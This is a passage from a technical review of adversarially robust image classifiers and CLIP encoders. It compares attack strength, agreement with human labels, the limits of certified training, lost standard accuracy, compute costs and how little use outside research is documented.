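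Robust accuracies for these encoders are hard to compare. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers are much stronger than the 16-bit attacks used in an earlier study. The 2025 paper's tests use only two of the losses in AutoAttack.

Robustness to small changes has not made these models better at handling natural variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on classification, outlining objects and answering questions about pictures. Robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

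Robust ImageNet classifiers also have different class boundaries from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four such classifiers with AutoAttack accuracies between 42% and 62% at 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the classifiers gave different labels with high confidence, for example "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier's label matched a person's choice about 50% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice about 86% of the time.

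The 50% is partly a result of the study's design. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with each choice, and the average over all four has to be 50%. Agreement with 17 other robust classifiers, which had no role in making the pictures, is more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore share some of people's judgements on these pictures, but clearly fewer than people share with each other. The study's main comparisons did not include ordinary classifiers, so they do not show whether robust training narrowed the gap.

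### How far certified training has gone

Recent comparisons of deterministic certified training mostly use nothing larger than seven-layer convolutional networks and Tiny ImageNet, though De Palma reached 14.1% certified accuracy on downscaled ImageNet pictures at ε = 1/255. AdvXL reached 71.0% on full-size pictures at ε = 4/255, but this is accuracy measured under attack, which is not a proven bound.

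Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so work cited by Mao and colleagues recommends making these networks wider instead. Larger networks are also harder to verify, because the verifier's running time can grow exponentially with network size. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems, but its ImageNet certificates are for perturbations limited in ℓ2 norm.

### Standard accuracy lost

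Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the standard accuracy of 186 networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary classifiers. The first three columns of figures are for the ten most robust networks in each category, compared with ordinary classifiers trained without extra data. The last column is for all robust networks whose exact architecture also has a published ordinary result:

| Category | Mean standard accuracy, top ten | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap with the same architecture |
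|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.65% | 5.1 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.80% | 4.9 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 74.87% | 15.1 | 21.2 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 77.94% | 4.6 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

None of these columns isolates the effect of robust training. The ordinary models in the first two comparisons often have different architectures, and many of the robust models trained on generated images that the ordinary ones lacked. The gaps also leave out AdvXL and the transformer of Wu and colleagues, whose standard accuracies are higher than those of any robust model in Bunzel's data for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. AdvXL's accuracy of 83.9% is above the median for ordinary ImageNet models (82.5%) but well below the best (91.0%).

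Mao and colleagues' benchmark gives a more direct comparison, because every method used the same network and no extra data. These are the percentage points of standard accuracy that each lost relative to ordinary training:

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Lost with PGD | Lost with MTL-IBP | Lost with IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 2.6 | 12.5 | 23.8 |
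| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 12.6 | 37.0 | 42.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 1.2 | 12.0 | 21.2 |

On photographs, MTL-IBP lost about three to ten times as much accuracy as PGD training. The ratio was highest at the smallest ε because PGD training lost so little accuracy there.

### Training and verification time

Wang and colleagues cite estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Training the record-setting networks takes far more computation, mainly because the networks and datasets are larger. AdvXL used about 15 times the computation of the previous best ImageNet network. Wu and colleagues trained their largest transformer for 10,000 epochs on a TPU v4-256 system, at 3.18 batches of 1,024 pictures per second. If an epoch means 50,000 pictures, as is usual on CIFAR-10, the training took about 43 hours.

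A small laboratory can fine-tune an existing model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* made a CLIP encoder, the smaller ViT-B/16, robust in about 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The larger ViT-L/14 took about six days on four A100s. Captioning the ImageNet training pictures with a separate model took up to 10 more days on two.

With certified training, verifying the network afterwards takes much of the computing time. If each of 10,000 test pictures used the full 1,000 seconds that Mao and colleagues allowed, the test would take 116 days on one machine. The actual time is far shorter because certified networks have fewer unstable neurons. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, an IBP-trained network had about a third as many as one trained with the adversarial method EDAC.

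### Use outside research

All of these figures come from research benchmarks, and none of the studies documents a product in use that has an image classifier trained by one of these methods. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, write that the loss of standard accuracy can limit the adoption of adversarial training, and Bunzel argues that this loss matters for business decisions, but neither gives data on what companies do. A company could train a content filter or a face-recognition system this way without disclosing it, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody does.
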